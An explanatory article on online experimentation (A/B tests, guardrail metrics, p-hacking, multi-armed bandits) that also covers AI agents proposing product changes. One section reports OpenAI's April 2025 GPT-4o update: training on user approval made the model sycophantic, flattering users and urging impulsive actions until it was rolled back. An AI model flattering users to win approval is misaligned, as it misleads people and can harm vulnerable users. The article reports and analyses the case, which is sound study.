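# From human-reviewed A/B tests to bandits and automated online optimization

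## How a tested change reaches users

Companies that run search engines, online shops and video services constantly change their products, and they usually test a change on some users before releasing it to the rest. The standard tool is the A/B test, a randomized experiment in which one group of users sees the current version and another sees a changed version, and the company compares a number such as clicks or revenue between the two groups. Firms like Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Netflix run thousands to tens of thousands of these tests a year, according to Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on the subject.

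For a long time, a person read each test result and decided whether all users should get the change. Software now makes more of those decisions. Some programs send more users to the version that is performing better while the test is still running. Others choose which setting to try next, or keep retraining a model on what its users do. By 2026, AI agents were writing changes to recommendation systems and testing them on live traffic. Each method automates a different part of the work, and the parts are easiest to see in an ordinary A/B test.

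### One test at Bing

Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once tested a new ad layout that let advertisers add extra links under an ad, so that users could see what the advertiser's site offered and go straight to the right part of it. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) uses the test to explain the method to the public.

The test split users into two groups. The control group saw ads in the old layout, the treatment group saw them with the links, and the rest of the page was the same. Each version in a test is called a variant. Software typically assigns users to groups with a hash function, a formula that turns a user's identifier into a number that looks random but is the same every time. That number determines the group, so a returning user sees the same variant on each visit, and the user's habits don't affect which one.

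Random assignment matters because comparing people who happen to use a feature with people who don't easily leads to wrong conclusions. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give the example of Office 365, Microsoft's subscription software, where users who see more error messages are less likely to cancel. This happens because heavy users run into more errors and also tend to stay, not because errors make customers loyal. A randomized test puts about the same proportion of heavy users in each group, so heavy use doesn't distort the comparison.

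Bing judged the ad links by average revenue per user. This was the target metric, the number used to pick the winning variant. Revenue alone would be a poor measure, since a company could raise it for a while by filling the page with ads. So the test also had guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit even if it improves the target metric. Here they measured how users engaged with the search engine. The links raised revenue but hurt engagement, probably because they took up vertical space on the page. The guardrail metrics showed the harm but not its cause, so the team had to guess the cause and think of a fix. They lowered the average number of ads per search to win the space back. With that change, the feature earned tens of millions of dollars a year with no net harm to users.

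Guardrails also need a different statistical test from success metrics. At Spotify, according to *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), the data have to show an improvement in a success metric, but for a guardrail they have to rule out a drop larger than a threshold. Failing to find a drop isn't enough, because a small test is likely to miss a real one.

### When a difference counts

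Two random groups never behave exactly alike. Show both the same page and their revenue per user will still differ a little, so an analyst has to ask whether the gap between treatment and control is larger than accident would produce. Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*, set out the usual calculation. The estimated effect is the difference between the group averages,

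$$\hat\tau = \bar Y_{\text{treatment}} - \bar Y_{\text{control}},$$

and the test statistic is this difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would bounce around if one repeated the random split many times. With large groups and no true effect, the statistic follows a standard normal curve. At the customary 5% level the result counts as statistically significant when the statistic lies above 1.96 or below −1.96. A change that did nothing at all would produce a value that extreme about one time in twenty.

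A 5% significance threshold gives limited protection to a company that runs thousands of tests. Out of 1,000 changes with no effect, about 50 would show a significant result, and about half of those would look like improvements. Bing's relevance team, several hundred people whose task was to raise one metric by 2% a year, guarded against this by testing each successful change a second time and counting only the effect in the repeat toward the 2%.

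The opposite trouble is missing effects that are real. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$ at the 5% level, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

users, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the metric. Larsen and colleagues work through a shop whose visitors spend $1.25 each on average, with a standard deviation of $6. Detecting a 5% change in spending takes 147,456 users per variant, which a small startup can manage. But a company with $50 billion in revenue may care about a change of 0.02%, worth $10 million a year, and for that the formula calls for 9.2 billion users in each group. There aren't that many people.

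Analysts can use the CUPED method to run a test with fewer users. It adjusts each user's figure for that user's behavior before the test, which multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between earlier and current behavior. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance, and with it the required number of users, roughly in half. Live traffic is still scarce, and several automated methods are appealing partly because they are meant to use it more efficiently.

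### Five steps, and who did them

A change like the ad links goes through five steps. Someone proposes it, some users see it, software measures its effect, someone decides what to do with it, and it ships to everybody.

At Bing in the early 2010s, employees proposed changes and chose which ones to try, but they were not especially good at choosing. Kohavi, Tang and Xu recount that in 2012 an employee suggested lengthening each ad's headline by adding the first line of the text below it. The idea sat in a backlog of hundreds for more than six months, until a developer noticed that it would be easy to code and implemented it. A few hours into the test, an alert went off because revenue was unusually high, which is usually the sign of a bug such as double billing. In this case the increase was real. Revenue rose 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significant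 harm to the main user-experience metrics.

Software already handled showing the change to users. A team at Bing would start with a small share of users and then raise the treatment group to about 10%. Kohavi counted more than 250 experiments running on a typical day. The paper he was summarizing, *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2013), put the number running at once above 200. Almost every user was in about 15 of them at once. There was "no single Bing any more", in Kohavi's words, because the variants could be combined in some 30 billion ways.

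Software also did the measuring at Bing, where a two-week test with 10% of users in each group required processing about four terabytes of data. The platform regularly checked for experiments that were going badly and e-mailed their owners. If the damage to key metrics was severe, it shut the experiment down automatically, but shipping a change still required a person.

That person sat on the product team that had built the change. Kevic, Murphy and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Experimentation in Continuous Deployment*, studied 21,220 Bing experiments from 2014 onward and found that after a run, the team could modify the change, give it to all users, or abandon it. The whole process took 42 days on average, with repeated runs of a week or two each. Teams typically repeated a run because they had found a problem that could have hurt users or the business. Code from 33.4% of the experiments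 eventually reached all users. Teams spent much of the process fixing changes between runs, as happened with the ad links, and rarely made a single yes-or-no decision at the end.

Bing was not unusual in leaving this to people. Quin, Weyns and colleagues reviewed 141 studies in *A/B Testing* (2023) and found that the most common uses of a result were choosing a feature (71 studies) and continuing or halting its rollout (24). The result of one test triggered the next in only four studies. The difference between these counts is large, though counts of published research are only a rough guide to what companies do.

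### A search with two filters

The five steps, repeated thousands of times, amount to a search, which Kohavi, Tang and Xu compare to climbing a hill. Every possible version of the product is a point on a landscape, and the height at that point is the target metric. Each proposal is a step to a new point, usually a nearby one, and the company keeps the step if the test shows it leads upward. They list "fitness function" among the older synonyms for the target metric. Programmers use the same term for the score that decides which candidates survive in an evolutionary algorithm.

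Only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. In products that teams had already refined for years, such as Bing and Google, the rate was closer to 10–20%. The ideas that worked typically moved a key metric by 0.1% to 2%. This record is the best argument for using a metric to choose changes, because the people who proposed the failed ideas had expected them to work.

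A search of this kind can also get stuck at a local optimum. Bing spent about two years and more than $25 million on blending results from Facebook and Twitter into its pages, and repeated tests showed no significant gain. Each failed test was evidence against only one version of the idea, and the next version might have worked, so people had to judge from the pattern of results that the whole strategy should be abandoned.

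In the ordinary cycle, a change is first tested against metrics, then reviewed by people before it can launch. *Improving Search with rigorous testing* gives 2023 figures for Google's search engine: 719,326 quality tests with paid raters, 124,942 side-by-side comparisons in which raters saw results with and without a change, 16,871 experiments on live traffic and 4,781 launches. One launch can draw on several experiments, so dividing launches by experiments does not give a success rate. A live experiment usually starts with 0.1% of users. Experienced engineers and data scientists, along with legal and privacy experts, then review the data for every proposed change and decide whether it launches.

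The second filter adds information that the metric doesn't contain. Kohavi, Tang and Xu want the decision to draw on surveys and the cost of maintaining new code as well as on the experiment. Sometimes people ship a change even though it worsens the metric. Bing's ads team released a package of changes every month, and it released a few packages that it knew would lower revenue because of legal requirements or limits on ad space. It is harder to establish how often reviewers catch a harmful change that has passed its metrics.

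A reviewer's judgment can itself be turned into a fixed rule. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes the standard rules that companies like Netflix, which runs thousands of tests a year, use to decide which variant to launch based on a test's results. A simple rule might be to ship any change that significantly raises the target metric and breaches no guardrail. The paper proposes judging such rules by the total gain they would have produced over a large set of past experiments. Spotify has a rule that turns a test's results into a recommendation on whether to ship. A program can apply a rule this explicit, and individual changes may then ship without anyone reviewing them, so a person who wants to keep control has to examine the rule itself.

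### What each method hands to software

The methods in the table differ in which of the five steps they automate. The first row is Bing's process, for comparison.

| Method | What software does | What a person can still look at |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test with review | Assigns users, measures effects, stops badly harmful tests | The change, its results, and the decision to ship |
| Multi-armed bandit, which shifts traffic toward the better variants during the test | Assigns users, measures, and decides each variant's share of traffic | Every variant before it goes live, the reward the algorithm tries to raise, the traffic shares |
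| Contextual bandit, which picks a variant for each user or situation | The same, case by case, so that there may never be one winner to ship | The list of variants, the user information the algorithm draws on, the reward, the log of choices |
| Automatic tuning of settings | Proposes the next settings to try, assigns users, measures | The permitted ranges, the target and guardrails, the final settings before they ship |
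| Continuous online learning, which keeps updating a deployed model from user behavior | Produces new model weights and ships them repeatedly | The training objective, the incoming data, overall metrics; the weights themselves are close to unreadable |
| AI agents that propose changes | Write the change, test it, rank the results | The starting idea, the code, the agent's explanation, the results before launch |

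A bandit combines the last two steps. A variant that receives 95% of the traffic has more or less shipped, even if nobody decided to ship it. People still control which variants the bandit can choose from, since they wrote them. Automatic tuning loosens that control a little, because the algorithm proposes combinations nobody wrote down, though always within a space that people defined. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this restriction as the chief weakness of conventional tuning, which can adjust numbers within fixed ranges but can't invent new logic or explain why a configuration failed.

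Their alternative, which runs at YouTube, uses two AI agents to write and test changes to the recommendation model. People supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. Engineers are somewhat more involved in the system that *AgentX* (2026) describes at the Chinese video app Kuaishou. They review proposed ideas before any coding starts. If a test moderately worsens a guardrail metric, the case goes to a person. If the damage is severe, the change is blocked outright.

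The table shows only a rough progression from full human control to none. An agent's proposal is a piece of code with a written reason attached, which a reviewer can read much as Bing's reviewers read a colleague's. A weight update in a continuously trained model has neither readable code nor a written reason. The difficulty with agents is volume. Wang and colleagues report on the order of 100 experiments a week, against one to ten for the human workflow, so reviewers may not read every change even though they could read any one of them.

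A single product can use several of the methods in the table at once, so the table is not a timeline. For instance, a product might use a bandit for headlines, automatic tuning for the ranking formula and a plain A/B test for a redesign. One method can also be part of another. The agents at YouTube and Kuaishou both rely on A/B tests with live users for their final measure of success. *RecHarness* (2026) uses a bandit to guide what an AI agent tries next on a recommendation model, because an agent that chose its own direction explored too widely and wasted expensive trials.

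## What reviewers catch and what they miss

Companies don't publish how many harmful changes their reviewers stop or miss. The evidence comes mostly from single cases, which employees usually wrote up because a result had surprised them. Cases chosen that way can't give a success rate, but they show what people found when they investigated a misleading number, and what happened when a reviewer's judgment conflicted with a metric.

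### A bug that raised revenue by 30%

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a bug in one Bing experiment gave users very poor search results, and that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had two top long-term goals, to increase its share of all web searches and its revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to raise both. A program that shipped any change that raised queries and revenue would have shipped the bug.

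The gains came from people who didn't find what they wanted. They searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant next to such bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money until its customers leave for a competitor. A search engine test that lasts a week or two captures the extra revenue but ends before most of the users leave.

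The team worked out what to measure instead by taking query share apart. Query share is the number of distinct queries on Bing in a month divided by the number on all search engines. Bing can easily count only its own queries, and that count is a product of three terms:

$$\frac{\text{distinct queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{distinct queries}}{\text{session}}$$

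A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to judge an A/B test, because the experimenters set the size of each group. Queries per session is hard to interpret, because it may rise when people need more attempts to find an answer and may fall when they find it faster or give up. Sessions per user is the one term that clearly ought to rise, since satisfied people come back more often. It became a key part of Bing's target metric, and Kohavi and colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail on revenue gains.

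Sessions per user is the better metric, but it is harder to use. Its margin of error hardly shrinks as a test runs longer, whereas with most metrics it shrinks as more users enter the test. A team therefore has to put more users into the test each day, and traffic was already scarce.

### Numbers that were wrong

Bing's software had recorded the queries and revenue correctly, but in a test at Skype, Microsoft's calling service, the data was faulty. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) describes the test, which tried a new screen asking users how satisfied they were. Ratings rose by 8%, which was surprisingly large for a change to a survey screen. The team investigated and found a bug that kept the new version from sending poor ratings to Microsoft. The loss of data differed by 13% between the two groups. After the team fixed the bug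 and reran the test, the difference in ratings disappeared.

Missing data can also make the same change look harmful in one analysis and helpful in another. OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking app, tested showing new users one introductory screen instead of three. The change seemed to lower engagement among new users but raise it across all users. Among new users, the treatment group was about 4% larger than the control group, which a random split of that size shouldn't produce. A bug in the old version had stopped the app from reporting users who gave up during the introduction, so the control group was missing some of its least interested users. With the bug fixed, the change made no improvement for either population. Someone who read only the results for all users, where the group sizes looked normal, would have counted the change as a success.

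*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) says that bugs like these are perhaps the most common reason people at Microsoft misread a test. Most teams there compute hundreds of metrics for each experiment but use only a handful to decide whether to ship. The rest help them judge whether those few are trustworthy. Software can flag unequal group sizes without a reviewer, but many bugs are specific to one product and follow no general pattern a program could look for.

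Investigation can also save a profitable change that a rule based on click rate would reject. On the home page of MSN, Microsoft's news site, a team moved a block of links from near the bottom to a higher position, and the block's click rate fell by 40%. The rate fell because the number of times users saw the block rose by 200%, while clicks on it rose by only 74%. Revenue increased because the links in this block earned more than the ones that lost clicks.

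### Twyman's law

Analysts apply a rule of thumb called Twyman's law, named after the British audience researcher Tony Twyman, to results like Skype's 8%. It holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. This is because large real improvements are very rare in a mature product, and bugs that look like them are more common.

Sometimes a result that looks like a bug is real, as when Bing tested longer ad headlines and revenue rose 12%. Bing replicated the experiment several times over a long period. Kohavi, Tang and Xu write that Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year and that a simple feature brings an improvement this big only once every few years.

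Suppose one experiment in 1,000 has a bug that fakes a gain of that size. Over three years, Bing would then see about 30 false gains for each real one. A program that discarded every such result would be right 30 times out of 31, but its one mistake would cost Bing over $100 million a year. Accepting them all would ship 30 bugs, so it is worth having a person investigate each one.

But Twyman's law only prompts people to check surprising results. Most real improvements are small, so a bug that adds 1% looks like an ordinary success. People are even less likely to suspect a result of "no change". In one Skype test of video quality on phones, the first analysis found no difference between the groups and no problem with the data. The team later discovered that more than 10% of the video data was missing, so it couldn't tell whether the change had done nothing or its effect was hidden in the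 missing data.

The law doesn't help when the gain is real but the change is still bad. Greg Linden, who had worked at Amazon, recalled such a case in a blog post about the Bing paper. Pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon because they raised revenue in the very short term. They stayed on the site for months, until the staff could show that the ads were hurting customers' long-term happiness, and revenue with it.

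Linden tells this in a few lines, without dates or figures, so it is weak evidence. Unlike with the Bing bug, nobody had to investigate to see that pop-up ads might annoy people. But by Linden's account, Amazon took the ads down only once someone had a long-term result to compare with the short-term one, and getting that result took months.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had people who saw a problem before launch. It shipped the change anyway.

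The change was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made such updates. Engineers tested many small adjustments to the training separately and then combined them. During one stage of training, the model wrote responses and software scored each one with several reward signals. The software then adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

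*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the decision, drawing on *The New York Times*'s interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had created many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then tried these on some of ChatGPT's users in A/B tests. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day.

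HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk with a model to get a feel for its behavior. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. Three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, meaning its habit of flattering users and agreeing with them to please them. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, though some testers felt that the behavior was slightly off and some worried more about tone and style. The testers had no measurement to support their concerns because OpenAI's launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy, even though the company's own guidelines for its models discouraged it. Anthropic, a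 competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

OpenAI had to weigh an update's good test results against a few people's unfavorable impressions, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI found that the model also fueled anger and urged people toward impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night, the company changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

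OpenAI thinks that training changes that had each looked good separately may have combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs-up data probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Training had pushed the model toward answers that users approve of, and the A/B test was poorly suited to catch the problem because it also measured approval, through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model.

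Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in the rollback, from late March, was sycophantic too, as chief executive Sam Altman had acknowledged in a post about the last couple of updates. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. A less flattering default model, GPT-5, arrived in August. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so its launch can't explain all of these cases, and a newspaper's collection of cases can't establish how often the chatbot was the cause. Tech Times reported that in June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on matters including sycophancy and user retention.

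After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, and to act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers.

The software developer Simon Willison wrote on the day OpenAI published its account that the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That is easier to say in hindsight, because people's hunches about product changes are often wrong, as the many failed ideas at Microsoft showed. If any tester's unease could stop a launch, OpenAI would presumably hold back some good updates. It hasn't published how often its testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out fine.

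But the Microsoft teams' poor record was in predicting whether a change would raise a metric, and an A/B test is a better way to find that out than a person's judgment. OpenAI's testers were instead judging whether the model behaved as the company wanted. The A/B test hadn't measured that, so its good result was weak evidence that the testers were wrong.

### Stopping while the result looks good

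People who watch a test can also make its result less reliable. The 5% significance threshold is designed for an analyst who checks the result once, at a time fixed in advance, but many analysts look every day and can stop whenever they like. If a change does nothing, the measured difference still fluctuates by chance, and each look is another opportunity to find it large enough to be significant. With ten evenly spaced looks, the probability that at least one shows a significant difference is about 19%. Stopping a test because it has just reached significance is a form of p-hacking, named after the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one measured if the change has no effect.

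Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, looked for this behavior among customers of Optimizely, a service for testing web pages. They started with all 9,214 experiments begun there in April 2014 and kept 2,101 with suitable data, from 916 accounts. Customers could open a dashboard at any time, see how confident they could be that a variant beat the current page, and end the test. The researchers had daily figures for every test, so they could see what a customer would have seen on the day of stopping.

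A test may end at high confidence simply because the customer planned the right length, so finding many such tests doesn't show that customers stop because of the confidence figure. The researchers therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just below a threshold with cases just above it. Tests at 89.4% and 89.6% confidence are practically the same, and which side of the threshold a test lands on is a matter of chance. But the dashboard rounded the first to 89% and the second to 90%. If customers stop much more often when they see 90%, the displayed number is the likely reason.

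The odds of stopping a test rose by a factor of five to eight at the threshold in the models that fit a curve on each side of it and found a jump there. The study estimates that 57% of experimenters whose tests came near 90% confidence p-hacked, and that this raised the share of false discoveries among their significant results from 33% to 42%. Customers stopped tests sooner when the results were good. They reacted to a winning variant at 90% or 95% confidence, but to a losing one only when the dashboard gave it a 1% chance of beating the current page.

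These figures are less certain than they look. The researchers tried 15 widths for the band around the threshold. At 90% confidence, they detected the jump in nine of them, counting a width if the jump was significant at the lenient 10% level in either of two statistical models. At 95%, they detected it in five. In another version of the study, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018), the same team estimates the share of p-hackers at 73% and the resulting false discovery rate at 40%.

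Other researchers found little or no p-hacking on a different testing service. *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020) covers 2,482 tests that 245 online retailers ran between 2014 and 2017. The dashboard gave retailers a reason to stop a test when its result passed 95% confidence, by moving the result from a "pending" section to an "actionable" one and changing its color. If retailers had been stopping at that point, their final p-values should have clustered just below 0.05. The study found little or no such clustering, and simulations indicated that even a modest amount of p-hacking would have been visible. A later version, *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, checked several thresholds in 2,270 tests and again found essentially no p-hacking.

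Both findings may be right for the customers studied. In 89% of the retailers' tests, the target was the conversion rate, typically the share of visits that end in a purchase, and a retailer that fools itself about purchases loses money. The Optimizely study measured clicks anywhere on the page, the service's default goal, but its data didn't show whether that was the customer's main concern. Incentives also vary, and Berman and colleagues point out that an advertising agency testing its own campaign has a strong reason to report a win.

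Most false discoveries would occur even without early stopping. By the 2018 estimate, a third of the p-hackers' significant results would have been false anyway. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, which covers 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform, estimates that 18% to 25% of significant results are false in tests at the 5% level, mostly because about 70% of the changes had no effect. A reviewer who waits for the planned end of each test would still approve many useless changes. Software is the better choice for deciding when to stop, and in 2015 Optimizely introduced statistics designed to stay valid even if customers keep checking the results.

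### What a reviewer needs

A program could replace a reviewer who only compares a confidence figure with a threshold. Reviewing each change is worthwhile when the reviewer can see the change itself, has time to investigate it and has the authority to overrule the metric.

Letting reviewers see the change is the easiest part to arrange while people still write the changes. Bing's broken results were obvious to anyone who opened the page, and OpenAI's testers could talk with the model. But the testers saw only the finished model's behavior, and couldn't tell from a conversation which of the combined training changes had caused it.

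Time is harder to find. The ranking bug was one of five puzzling results in the 2012 Bing paper, and each took several people weeks to months to explain. A company that runs 10,000 experiments a year can investigate only a few that thoroughly. If it picks the most surprising results, as Twyman's law suggests, it will catch many of the large bugs but leave most of the modest, plausible gains unexamined. HH's good test results were plausible, and they got a second look only because OpenAI had people try every model before launch, regardless of its test results.

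OpenAI's promise gives its testers a stronger position on paper than they had in April 2025, but their power also depends on the company's other goals. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. HH had won its A/B test partly by bringing people back every day, so a tester who objected to a similar model after October would have been arguing against a company target as well as a test result.

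## Multi-armed bandits: traffic moves before anyone decides

An A/B test shows some visitors the worse version even when the data are right and the reviewer is careful. Suppose a shop tests two versions of a page on 100,000 visitors, split equally. One version turns 5.0% of visitors into buyers and the other 4.5%. The 50,000 people who see the worse version make 2,250 purchases. They would have made 2,500 with the better version, so the shop loses 250 purchases during the test. Even if the worse version is clearly behind halfway through, half of the remaining visitors still see it.

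A multi-armed bandit reduces this cost by sending more visitors to the better-performing version while the test is still running. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them, each with a different unknown payout rate, wants to spend every coin on the best machine but has to spend some finding out which one it is. Researchers call the variants arms. The reward is the number the algorithm tries to increase, in this case 1 for a purchase and 0 for a visit without one. Exploration means showing an arm that doesn't currently look best in order to learn about it.

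### Regret and its lower limit

The 250 lost purchases are an example of regret, the reward lost by not having used the best arm from the start. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, give the standard definition. Let $\mu_a$ be the true average reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ the highest of these averages, $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$ the arm's shortfall, and $N_a(T)$ the number of the first $T$ visitors who see arm $a$. Then

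$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_a \Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. The formula multiplies each arm's shortfall by the number of visitors who can be expected to see it, then adds up the results. For the shop this is 0.005 × 50,000 = 250.

An algorithm can't avoid regret entirely, because it has to show the worse arm to some visitors to find out that it is worse. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved how many visitors this takes in the long run. For every arm that isn't the best,

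$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a,\mu^*)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

In words, the number of visitors who see a worse arm must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of total traffic. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how easily two rates can be distinguished from data. It is small when the rates are close, so similar arms take more visitors to separate. The theorem applies to algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$, whatever the true rates are. This excludes rules like "always show A", which has no regret if A is best but high regret otherwise.

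For the shop's two pages, KL is about 0.00027. In the long run, each time total traffic grows tenfold, an algorithm that exactly meets the bound sends roughly 8,500 more visitors to the worse page and loses about 42 more purchases. With an even split, the loss grows in proportion to traffic, from 250 purchases at 100,000 visitors to 2,500 at a million.

### Epsilon-greedy, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

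The obvious rule, showing whichever arm has the best average so far, performs badly because early averages are unreliable (Scott, 2014, *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy*). If the better page has an unlucky first day, the rule stops showing it, and without new visitors its average can't recover.

Epsilon-greedy fixes this by giving a fraction $\varepsilon$ of visitors a random arm. In *Multi-Armed Bandits and the Stitch Fix Experimentation Platform*, Amadio describes how the online clothing company Stitch Fix implements it. With $K$ arms and a single leader, a visitor sees the leader with probability $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$ and each other arm with probability $\varepsilon/K$. If $\varepsilon$ is 10% and there are two arms, the leader gets 95% of the visitors and the other arm 5%.

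That 5% stays the same long after the worse page has clearly lost. The shop loses another 25 purchases for every further 100,000 visitors, so regret grows linearly instead of logarithmically. Engineers can lower $\varepsilon$ over time, but the results depend on how well they choose the schedule.

Upper confidence bound algorithms, or UCB, explore less blindly. They compute an optimistic estimate for each arm and show the arm with the highest one. The best-known version, UCB1, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, uses

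$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average so far, $N_a$ the number of visitors who have seen it and $t$ the number of visitors overall. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that of 10,000 visitors, 8,000 have seen page A and bought at a rate of 5.0%, while 2,000 have seen page B and bought at 4.5%. A's bonus is 4.8 percentage points and B's is 9.6, which gives totals of 9.8% and 14.1%. The next visitor therefore sees B. As more people see B, its bonus shrinks until A is ahead again.

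With rates this close together, UCB1 can explore far more than necessary. The guarantee that Kaufmann and colleagues quote for it allows over 20 times as many visits to the worse page as the Lai–Robbins bound requires. Later versions such as KL-UCB calculate the bonus more tightly and meet the bound. A practical drawback of UCB is that every visitor sees the same arm until new results arrive, because its choice isn't random. On a busy site with slow logging, that can be thousands of people.

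Thompson sampling does choose at random. Each arm's chance of being shown equals the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best arm. In Scott's example, an arm with a 23% chance of being best has a 23% chance of getting the next visitor. When the reward is a yes or no, the method usually represents what is known about each arm's rate $\theta$ with a Beta distribution:

1. Before any data arrive, every rate between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. This is the distribution Beta(1, 1).
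2. When $y$ of an arm's $n$ visitors have bought, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting distribution by the probability of that result, which is proportional to $\theta^{y}(1-\theta)^{n-y}$. The product is Beta($1+y$, $1+n-y$), so updating an arm only means adding its purchases to one number and its other visits to the second.
3. For each new visitor, the software draws a random rate from every arm's distribution and shows the arm with the highest draw.

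Suppose each page has had 1,000 visitors, with 50 purchases on the better page and 45 on the worse. The two distributions overlap so much that the worse page gets the higher draw about 30% of the time. With 10,000 visitors each and the same purchase rates, that falls to about 5%. Exploration therefore declines without anyone setting a schedule, and it concentrates on the arms that might still be best. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), the method shows three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Epsilon-greedy would have given the two trailing arms equal shares, although one of them had almost no chance of being best.

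Kaufmann and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling meets the Lai–Robbins bound when rewards are yes or no. This version is also easy to run because it needs only two counters per arm. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (Kim, 2026) describes it as the default in experimentation platforms, which often update the traffic shares once a day or once a week instead of after every visitor.

### From medicine to web pages

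William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 to decide which treatment each patient should get, and Robbins gave the bandit problem its modern form in 1952. The problem had a reputation for being unsolvable. The mathematician Peter Whittle joked that Allied scientists had wasted so much effort on it during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany. By 2009 Yahoo was using UCB to choose the articles on its front page.

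Scott, a statistician at Google, made the economic case for using bandits online. In farming and manufacturing, experiments are expensive because each plot of land or manufactured item costs money. A website's visitors would have come anyway, so the main drawback of an experiment is that some of them get worse service. Changing a web page is also cheap. Scott concluded that adopting a change with no real benefit, which statisticians call a type I error, is "nearly costless" for an online service. He also concluded that bandits should be preferred for everything except high-level strategic decisions.

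This is a good argument when the two versions are about equally good and equally easy to maintain. A shop loses nothing by choosing either of two equally effective headlines. But new features add code that someone has to maintain, and the argument also depends on the logged reward being correct.

Google built the approach into Content Experiments, part of Google Analytics. Scott explained the rules in a post (Google, 2013). The software recalculated each page's share of the traffic twice a day. After at least two weeks, it declared a winner if a new page had a 95% probability of beating the original. It also ended the experiment once there was a 95% probability that switching away from the leading page would gain less than 1% of that page's conversion rate. This rule let it stop when two good pages were practically tied.

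Scott simulated a site with 100 visits a day, an original page that converts at 4% and a new one that converts at 5%. A conventional test with a 95% chance of detecting the difference would take 223 days. Over 500 simulated runs, the bandit finished 175 days sooner on average, saved about 98 conversions and picked the right page 96.4% of the time. With six pages, the conventional test would take 919 days, while the bandit took 88 on average.

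These savings overstate the benefit of moving traffic. Much of the gain comes from stopping early, while the conventional test in the comparison had to run to its full planned length. An A/B test can also stop early if its statistics allow for repeated checks. The simulated conversion rates also stayed constant, whereas real ones change from day to day. In a harder simulation in Scott's paper, with conversion rates of 0.1% and 0.11%, the bandit found the better version in only 84 of 100 runs.

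### Bandits on live traffic

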